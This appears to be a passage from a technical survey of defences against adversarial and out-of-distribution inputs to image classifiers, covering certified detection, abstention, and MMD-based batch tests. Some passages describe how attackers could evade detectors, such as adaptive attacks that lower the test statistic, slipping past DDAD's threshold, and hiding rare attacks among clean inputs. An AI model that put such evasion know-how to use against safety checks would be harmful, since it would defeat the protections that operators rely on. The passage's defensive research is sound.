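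final probability = *m* × classifier's probability + (1 − *m*) / *K*.

If *m* is small, the final probabilities are nearly equal, even when the classifier gives one class a probability near 1. The system takes the largest final probability as its confidence and flags a picture when that confidence is low. Since the classifier's probability is never above 1, the confidence is at most *m* + (1 − *m*)/*K*. With ten classes and an *m* of at most 0.3, it can't exceed 0.37.

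The guarantee therefore needs only an upper limit on *m* for all the pictures an attacker could make from a given OOD picture. ProoD finds one by tracking lower and upper bounds on every number through the second network. Suppose two inputs are 0.50 and 0.20, each can change by 0.01, and a unit computes twice the first minus three times the second. Its output must lie between 0.35 and 0.45. Repeating this layer by layer gives a limit on *m* that no attack within the budget can exceed, though it may be higher than any value an attack can reach. The second network is trained to keep this limit low for outliers.

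The certificate guarantees that no picture within 0.01 (about two and a half brightness levels) of a particular OOD picture gets a confidence above a certain value. It does not cover changes to clean pictures, so it offers no protection against ordinary adversarial inputs. Meinke and colleagues chose this because robustness around clean pictures usually lowers accuracy.

They summarise the certificates as a guaranteed AUROC, the chance that a random clean picture has a higher confidence than the certified limit for a random OOD picture. The results below are for Restricted ImageNet, where all the clean pictures show animals.

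| OOD data | Outlier exposure, no attack | Outlier exposure, attacked | ProoD, no attack | ProoD, attacked | ProoD, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 0.969 | 0.002 | 0.969 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| Aircraft | 0.997 | 0.004 | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.674 |
| Cars | 0.999 | 0.018 | 0.999 | 0.662 | 0.657 |

ProoD matches outlier exposure when there is no attack, and its classification accuracy is similar, at 97.25% compared with 97.10%. The guaranteed values are only slightly below those measured under attack, so better attacks could do little more damage. The second network on its own has a guaranteed AUROC of 0.893 for aircraft, but only 0.928 without an attack. Combining it with the classifier weakens the guarantee but improves results on unaltered pictures.

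A detector can have a guaranteed AUROC of 0.67 and still have no guaranteed detections at the threshold its operators choose. Suppose 95% of clean pictures have a confidence above 0.6, two-thirds have one above 0.95, and the certified limit for every OOD picture is 0.95. The guaranteed AUROC is then about 0.67. But at a 5% false-alarm rate the threshold is 0.6, which is below the certified limit, so the certificates don't guarantee that the detector catches any attacked OOD pictures. In practice, Meinke and colleagues found that no method at the time, including theirs, could certify a useful limit on misses at a 5% false-alarm rate.

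ProoD's second guarantee covers inputs far from all the training data. A common type of network becomes more and more confident as an input moves away from that data in almost any direction. ProoD restricts the signs of the weights in the last layer of its second network so that, under a mild condition, ProoD's confidence instead falls towards 1/*K*, the value for a pure guess.

### Rejecting likely errors

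Guérin and colleagues recommend that a detector predict whether the model will get an input wrong, rather than where the input came from. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it answers correctly, and the ideal detector flags everything outside it. Each model has its own scope, so a builder who retrains the model has to set up the detector again.

This changes how many alarms are useful. In the example with 1,000 inputs, about 50 of the 59 alarms were false because the inputs were clean. Suppose the model would have misclassified 30 of those 50, as well as the 9 attacked inputs that the detector caught. Then 39 of the 59 alarms, about 66%, prevented a wrong answer. An altered picture that the model still labels correctly no longer needs an alarm.

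The new target also affects how to train the detector. Builders usually treat all the training data as normal, including inputs the model gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues left those inputs out when training a simple detector, which draws the smallest box around each class's features and flags anything outside the boxes. A few misclassified pictures can make a box much larger. Across 54 tests with new classes, altered pictures and attacks, the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, and the share of alarms that were right stayed at about 68%. The gain is small but consistent, and it requires no extra resources.

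Predicting errors is not easier in general, since a perfect error detector for two classes would also be a perfect classifier. An attacker can also look for errors that the detector wasn't designed to catch. Still, the builder can use labelled clean data to measure how many ordinary errors the detector catches, which isn't possible without labels.

### Abstaining when the label is uncertain

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a system that learns from feedback and can abstain when past examples don't determine the label. In each of *T* rounds, the system receives either a fresh clean draw or any input the attacker chooses, with no limit on perturbation size. It gives one of two labels or abstains, then sees the true label but not whether the input was clean. A wrong label always counts as an error, while abstaining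 counts as one only if the input was clean.

Suppose the inputs are numbers, and the true label is 0 below some unknown point and 1 above it. The learner answers only if the input is below a number it has seen with label 0 or above one it has seen with label 1, so it never gives a wrong answer. An attacker's inputs can only help the learner, because their true labels narrow the range where it doesn't answer.

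The learner abstains on some clean inputs. The *n*th clean input falls in the uncertain range only if it is the highest input labeled 0 or the lowest labeled 1 among the *n* clean inputs so far, which happens with probability at most 2/*n*. Over 10,000 clean inputs, this adds up to fewer than 20 abstentions on average. A learner that had to answer every time would do much worse, since an attacker could keep choosing inputs from the middle of the uncertain range.

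A learner that answers only when every possible rule agrees does not always work so well. For example, an unknown straight line might separate the two labels, with the clean inputs spread around a circle and all labeled 0. The learner would then abstain on every new clean input, for the same reason that half-planes can't be learned from clean data alone.

Goel and colleagues solve this by assuming that the learner knows the clean distribution, which lets it measure how much uncertainty remains. The learner answers only if one of the two labels would sharply reduce this uncertainty, and then it gives the other label. Each mistake therefore removes a large part of the uncertainty, so the learner can't make many. If one rule from a known class of VC dimension *d* determines all the true labels, the expected number of errors grows no faster than about *d*² × log *T*, however many inputs the attacker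 adds.

For a learner that doesn't know the clean distribution, the theory covers only classes of VC dimension 1 and boxes with sides parallel to the axes, and the number of errors can grow roughly as √*T*. The theory also requires the true label after every round. A hospital may eventually learn the right diagnosis for most of its patients, but an image classifier in a car usually gets no such feedback.

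## Testing inputs in batches

A single input may contain too little evidence of an attack for any single-input detector to work well. A test on a group of inputs can combine their evidence, so it can succeed even when the clean and attacked distributions overlap heavily.

### Why weak evidence adds up

Suppose a detector's score follows a bell curve with mean 0 for clean inputs and mean 0.5 for attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the two kinds are equally common, the best rule for classifying a single input puts the threshold halfway between the means, at 0.25, and is wrong 40% of the time.

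The average of *n* independent scores has a standard deviation of 1/√*n*, while the distance between the two means stays at 0.5. For a batch of 50, the standard deviation is about 0.14, and a threshold of 0.25 misclassifies about 4% of batches. For a batch of 100, the same threshold misclassifies about 0.6%.

These figures assume that each batch is either all clean or all attacked. If the attacker alters only a tenth of the inputs, the average moves by 0.05 instead of 0.5. To keep the error rate at 4%, the standard deviation of the average then has to be ten times smaller, which takes 100 times as many inputs, or about 5,000. The batch size needed grows with the inverse square of the attacked share, so halving the share quadruples the batch size.

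Averaging works poorly if a few attacked inputs stand out clearly. One attacked input with a score of 6 in a batch of 50 raises the average by about 0.12, which is less than the average's ordinary variation. But only about one clean input in a billion scores that high, so a single-input detector would catch the attacked one.

### The maximum mean discrepancy

For real inputs, nobody knows the two distributions, and a single score may not capture the difference between them. The usual batch test therefore compares the incoming batch directly with a reference set of clean inputs, and most often measures the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

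MMD starts from a kernel, a function *k*(*x*, *y*) that measures how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel, for instance, is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If *x* and *x*′ are independent clean inputs, and *y* and *y*′ are independent inputs from the incoming stream, then

MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2 × E[*k*(*x*, *y*)],

where E stands for the average. Suppose two clean inputs have an average similarity of 0.60, two incoming inputs 0.70, and a clean and an incoming input 0.55. MMD² is then 0.60 + 0.70 − 1.10 = 0.20. If both sources followed the same distribution, all three averages would be equal and MMD² would be zero.

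The kernel determines which differences the test can detect. If inputs are numbers and *k*(*x*, *y*) is *x* times *y*, MMD² is the squared difference between the two means, and the test misses any change in spread. The Gaussian kernel in effect compares the averages of infinitely many features at once, and its MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

With a finite sample, the operator estimates each average from all the pairs, without pairing any input with itself. A reference set of 100 clean inputs and a batch of 50 give 4,950 pairs within the reference set, 1,225 within the batch and 5,000 across the two. The estimate varies from sample to sample, so it will rarely be exactly zero, even for a clean batch.

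A good kernel makes the real difference large compared with this random variation. The defender can train one by adjusting its parameters to maximise

estimated MMD² / estimated standard deviation of that estimate,

since a higher ratio generally means greater detection power. This training requires examples of attacked inputs as well as clean ones. A kernel trained on one attack may work less well on others.

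### Setting the threshold by shuffling

The defender still needs to know how large the statistic can get by chance. To estimate this, a permutation test pools the reference set and the batch, divides the pool at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recomputes the statistic. It repeats the random division and the computation many times.

If the batch is clean, the original division is one more random division, so its statistic is equally likely to rank anywhere among the shuffled ones. With 100 shuffles, the defender flags the batch if at most four of them give a statistic at least as large as the original. A clean batch then has at most a 5 in 101 chance (just under 5%) of being flagged. The same argument applies to conformal p-values, and it works for any statistic.

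The guarantee also fails if the inputs are not independent. Suppose a batch of 100 clean pictures consists of 25 scenes with four nearly identical frames of each. In the example with bell curves, the average score then has a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.1, and a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms gives about 21%. Operators of video systems should therefore be careful about testing consecutive frames in the same batch.

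### Why early tests missed attacks

*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* applied an MMD test to images of handwritten digits, Android malware data and medical data. The test flagged sets containing adversarial inputs with a confidence above 80%, and 50 inputs were often enough. To find individual adversarial inputs, the researchers added an output class to the classifier and trained it to put those inputs there. The classifier caught more than 80% of them on two of the three datasets.

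Carlini and Wagner then tried the test on attacked CIFAR-10 images, and it usually found no difference between them and clean ones. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, got the same result with six attacks. They argued that the two distributions do differ, and that a better-designed test could detect the difference earlier tests had missed.

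One reason was that the earlier tests used a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels. Such a kernel treats all parts of the picture space alike and needs many samples to detect a difference in a small part. Gao and colleagues instead compared pictures by the features that a trained classifier computes just before its final layer. Attacks are designed to change a classifier's answer, so they tend to disturb these features much more than the pixels.

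The earlier tests also left the kernel's width at a default value. Gao and colleagues trained the kernel to increase the test's power, and their results suggest that tuning alone helps a good deal.

Gao and colleagues' third point is that an ordinary permutation test can give false alarms when inputs are not independent, as when an attacker produces several altered versions of one picture. The test can then indicate that two sets differ even if both come from the same source. Gao and colleagues replaced the test's shuffling with the wild bootstrap, which multiplies terms in the statistic by random numbers. Neighbouring numbers in the random sequence are correlated, so the resampled statistics reflect dependence between neighbouring inputs.

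### Sending flagged batches to a denoiser

An operator who rejects a flagged batch loses the clean inputs in it. DDAD, the system of Zhang and colleagues, tries to repair the batch instead. It compares each batch of 100 pictures with a clean reference batch, using a trained kernel like that of Gao and colleagues. If MMD² is below a fixed threshold, the batch goes straight to the classifier. Otherwise, a denoising network processes every picture in the batch before the classifier sees it.

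To train the denoiser, Zhang and colleagues added random noise to attacked pictures and had the network restore them. Training reduced the MMD between restored and clean pictures and the classifier's errors on the restored ones. They trained the kernel and the denoiser with one attack and tested the system with others.

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the system correctly classified 94.16% of clean images and 67.53% of attacked ones. The most robust of six comparison methods on the same network design reached 87.51% and 63.38%. On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, the system reached 78.61% and 53.85%, compared with 70.74% and 42.15% for the best alternative. Clean accuracy stays high because most clean batches never pass through the denoiser.

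Single-input classifiers have also improved. At the same budget, the leading CIFAR-10 entry in Bunzel's comparison is nearly as accurate as the batch method on clean pictures and about eight percentage points more accurate under attack, without waiting for a batch. The networks and attacks differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they don't suggest that high accuracy under attack requires batches.

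Zhang and colleagues also tried batch sizes from 10 to 110 and found that accuracy on clean pictures became stable only at about 100. In batches that mix clean and attacked pictures, accuracy falls from over 90% to about 80% as the attacked share rises from zero, because the test still passes many of these batches as clean. Once the share reaches about 30%, the test usually sends the whole batch to the denoiser, and accuracy declines more slowly, to about 70% when every picture is attacked.

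The defence depends heavily on the threshold. On ImageNet, accuracy under attack collapses when the threshold rises from 0.025 to 0.03. Unless the attack changed with the threshold, nearly all the attacked batches must have had an MMD² between those two values. The chosen threshold was 0.02, so an attacker would have to lower the MMD² by only about a fifth to a third to pass the test and reach a classifier with almost no defence.

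The published evaluation may not have tested an attacker who tries to avoid the denoiser. As printed, the attack on the full system changes each picture to raise the sum of MMD² and one hundredth of the classification loss. Raising MMD² makes the batch easier to flag, so such an attacker would lower it instead. If the code follows the printed algorithm, the reported accuracies may be too high.

### Testing for unusual spread and sensitivity

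MMD tests often need large batches, and *USAD* tries to reduce the number by looking for two specific signs of an attack. The first is a change in how widely the classifier's features are spread. For a kernel *k* on those features, the spread of the clean distribution is

*V* = E[*k*(*x*, *x*)] − E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)],

which is small if clean inputs have similar features. The first statistic is the squared difference between this spread and that of the batch.

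The second statistic measures sensitivity to noise. For each picture, the test makes 200 copies, adds slight random noise to each copy, and computes the covariance matrix of the copies' features. It then computes an MMD between the matrices of the clean pictures and those of the batch. Attacked pictures often lie close to a decision boundary, so their features may respond to noise differently.

USAD combines the two statistics, accounting for their correlation, and sets the threshold by shuffling, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255, it flagged all batches of 10 attacked pictures. Gao and colleagues' test flagged 29% of batches of that size and 83% of batches of 50. Smaller changes are still hard to detect. With a budget of 1/255, USAD flagged only 30% of batches of 50 pictures attacked with AutoAttack. There is also a little evidence from video, where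 81.5% of 65 attacked clips were detected.

Mixing clean inputs into a batch reduces the test's power. With a budget of 4/255 and batches of 50, USAD flagged 90% of batches when two-fifths of the pictures were attacked, and 35% when one-fifth were. The table gives results for smaller shares of attacked pictures, at a budget of 8/255 and with a reference set of 100 clean pictures.

| Attacked share | Batch of 50 | Batch of 100 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 500 | Batch of 1,000 |
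|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0% | 83.9% | 88.9% | 92.8% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 27.3% | 31.9% | 36.6% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 11.1% | 9.4% | 9.4% | 11.1% |

Flagging batches at random would give 5%, so the test has almost no power when 2% of the inputs are attacked. The small reference set is partly responsible. With *n* reference inputs and a batch of *m*, the precision of the comparison depends roughly on

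effective size = *n* × *m* / (*n* + *m*).

For *n* = 100, increasing the batch from 50 to 1,000 raises the effective size only from 33 to 91, and no batch can raise it above 100. If the attacked share falls from 10% to 5%, keeping the 65% power requires quadrupling the effective size from 33 to about 133, which is impossible with 100 reference pictures. An operator with more clean data should therefore enlarge the reference set as well. In the bell-curve example, 5,000 inputs were enough only because the clean mean was known exactly. With an estimated mean, the operator would need, for example, 10,000 incoming inputs and 10,000 reference inputs.

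A specialised statistic also misses some changes. Suppose clean scores have mean 0 and variance 1, while attacked scores have mean 0.5 and variance 0.8. If a fifth of the stream is attacked, the lower variance of the attacked scores exactly offsets the extra spread caused by their different mean, and the whole stream still has variance 1. A test of spread would miss this change at any batch size, even though the mean has moved. USAD's second statistic may catch some of these changes. Adding an ordinary MMD as well lowered the power against weak attacks from 77% to 61% at 1/255, so covering more kinds of difference can make the test worse at detecting the expected ones.

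The researchers also attacked their own test. One attack, with a budget of 4/255, increased the classifier's errors while reducing the test statistic. The test's power fell from 100% to 81.8% for batches of 10, but was 99.8% for batches of 20. When they used only the spread statistic and aimed the attack at it, power for batches of 10 fell from 100% to 18.6%. Combining the statistics therefore seems to help against adaptive attacks.

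A different adaptive attack, which took 200 steps per picture, was much more successful. USAD flagged only 44.8% of fully attacked batches of 50, while a recent single-input detector caught none of the pictures under the same kind of attack. High power against simpler attacks is therefore not a reliable guide to what a determined attacker could do.

### The costs of waiting for a batch

An operator can queue inputs until there are enough to test. At ten inputs per second, a batch of 100 takes ten seconds to fill. A clinic that receives 40 scans a day would need two and a half days. The system can answer immediately and run the test later, but then an alarm comes too late to prevent the harm.

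The operator can also test the latest 50 inputs each time a new one arrives. This gives earlier warnings, but each clean input is then included in 50 overlapping tests. The chance of a false alarm in at least one of them is well above the 5% for a single test, so the operator would need a stricter threshold.

A flagged batch also doesn't show which inputs were attacked. USAD can rank them by how much each one contributes to the statistic, but its guarantee covers only the whole batch. A second detector can then check each input in the flagged batch. Suppose 10 of the 50 inputs are attacked, and this detector has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 90%. It flags 9 attacked inputs and 2 clean ones, so 82% of its alarms are right. If the same detector checks 1,000 inputs with 10 attacks among them, only about 15% of its alarms are right. The batch test helps by narrowing the search, but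 only if the attacks arrive close together.

Harmless shifts cause a different kind of false alarm. *USAD* examined CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of pictures with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. The spread statistic flagged 9.75% of these harmless batches and the sensitivity statistic 7.77%, although both had a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. After the researchers raised the thresholds so that each statistic flagged only 1% of these batches, both still detected more than 99% of batches attacked at 4/255. An operator can adjust thresholds the same way, but would first have to collect examples of acceptable variation. The result covers only one mild shift and an attack that didn't try to evade the test.

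Larger batches make this problem worse. If scores follow a bell curve, a harmless drift of 0.05 changes the average exactly as much as an attack on a tenth of the inputs. A test on a batch of 5,000 therefore detects the drift as easily as the attack, and we can't tell from the average which one occurred.

Rare attacks stay hidden because they barely change the batch's statistics. An attacker who needs only one success, such as one misread road sign, can hide a single adversarial input among thousands of clean ones. Attackers can also choose their changes to keep the whole batch's statistics close to normal.

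### Using unlabelled inputs to decide what to reject

A system can examine inputs as a group and still judge each one separately. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) use a set of unlabelled test inputs to decide which of them to reject. They assume the attacker can choose any test inputs, with no perturbation budget.

The method first trains a classifier *h* on labelled clean data. It then looks for another classifier *c* from the same family that agrees with *h* on the training inputs but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs. (This ε is a tolerance for errors, not a perturbation budget.) If it finds one, it rejects every test input on which the two disagree and repeats the search on the rest. When it finds no further *c*, it labels the remaining inputs with *h*.

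Suppose the true label is 1 inside some unknown interval and 0 outside it. The training inputs are spread over [0, 1], and all have the label 1. The trained classifier *h* assigns 1 to [0, 1] and 0 elsewhere. Now suppose a fifth of the test inputs equal 3. A classifier that assigns 1 to [0, 4] fits the training data just as well as *h* but gives those inputs the opposite label. The training data can't determine which label is right, so the system rejects those inputs. If no test inputs had equaled 3, the system would not have needed to decide how to handle that value.

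The system makes few errors on the inputs it accepts because the true labelling rule is one of the candidates for *c*. That rule agrees with *h* on the training data, so the search would continue if the accepted inputs that *h* mislabels made up more than a share ε of the test inputs.

The system also rejects few clean inputs. If the family has VC dimension *d* and there are *n* training inputs, any *c* that agrees with *h* on all the training inputs disagrees with it on only about a fraction *d*/*n* of new clean inputs, apart from a logarithmic factor. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test set, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and the fraction of clean inputs rejected is at most about *d*/(*n*ε). Choosing ε = √(*d*/*n*) makes both limits about √(*d*/*n*). For *d* = 10 and *n* = 100,000, that is about 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms.

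With clean data alone, a learner couldn't know which of many possible holes in its data contained the OOD inputs. Here the learner also has the test inputs, which show it where to look. It doesn't need a gap between clean and attacked data, but the true labels must follow a rule in the chosen family, including on the attacked inputs.

The guarantee also allows wrong answers on up to a share ε of the test set, so an attacker who alters fewer inputs than that could succeed with all of them. It doesn't limit how many altered inputs the system rejects, so an attacker can make it refuse to answer them. The search for *c* amounts to training a new classifier in each round, and no known method is sure to find *c* for neural networks. A large network can also have a VC dimension far above the number of training examples, which makes the limit on errors useless.

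### Whether batches escape the single-input limit

The limit on power also applies to batches if we treat each batch as one large input and measure the total variation distance (TV) between clean and attacked batches. In the bell-curve example, the TV is about 0.20 for one input and 0.92 for 50 independent inputs from the same source. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best detector has a power of about 13% on one input and 97% on a batch of 50. Batching therefore raises the limit a great deal, unless the attack leaves the distribution unchanged.

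The higher power applies to deciding whether the group as a whole is clean, not whether a particular input is. Suppose an attacker alters each input in a stream independently with probability one half, and the defender knows both distributions. Each input then carries no information about the others, so the best verdict on any one input depends only on its own score. That verdict is wrong 40% of the time, even if the defender looks at 5,000 other inputs.

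In practice the defender doesn't know the attacked distribution or how common attacks are, but other inputs can help estimate both. *Beyond Perturbations* improves individual decisions this way. The extra inputs can bring a detector closer to the best possible single-input rule, but the detector can't do better than that rule if the inputs are independent.

When inputs are grouped by source, a conclusion about the group also applies to each member. In *Hypothesis-Driven Deep Learning for Out of Distribution Detection*, Jayawardana, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) used a permutation test to compare groups of 100 pictures of single bacterial cells with species the classifier had been trained on. None of the pictures were adversarial. All the pictures in a group showed the same strain or species, so evidence that the group was unfamiliar applied to every cell in it.

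A security team can similarly test the last 50 inputs from each user account. If an account sends only adversarial inputs, the test can justify blocking the account even when no single input looks suspicious. The test loses most of this advantage if the attacker spreads the inputs over many accounts or mixes them with clean ones.
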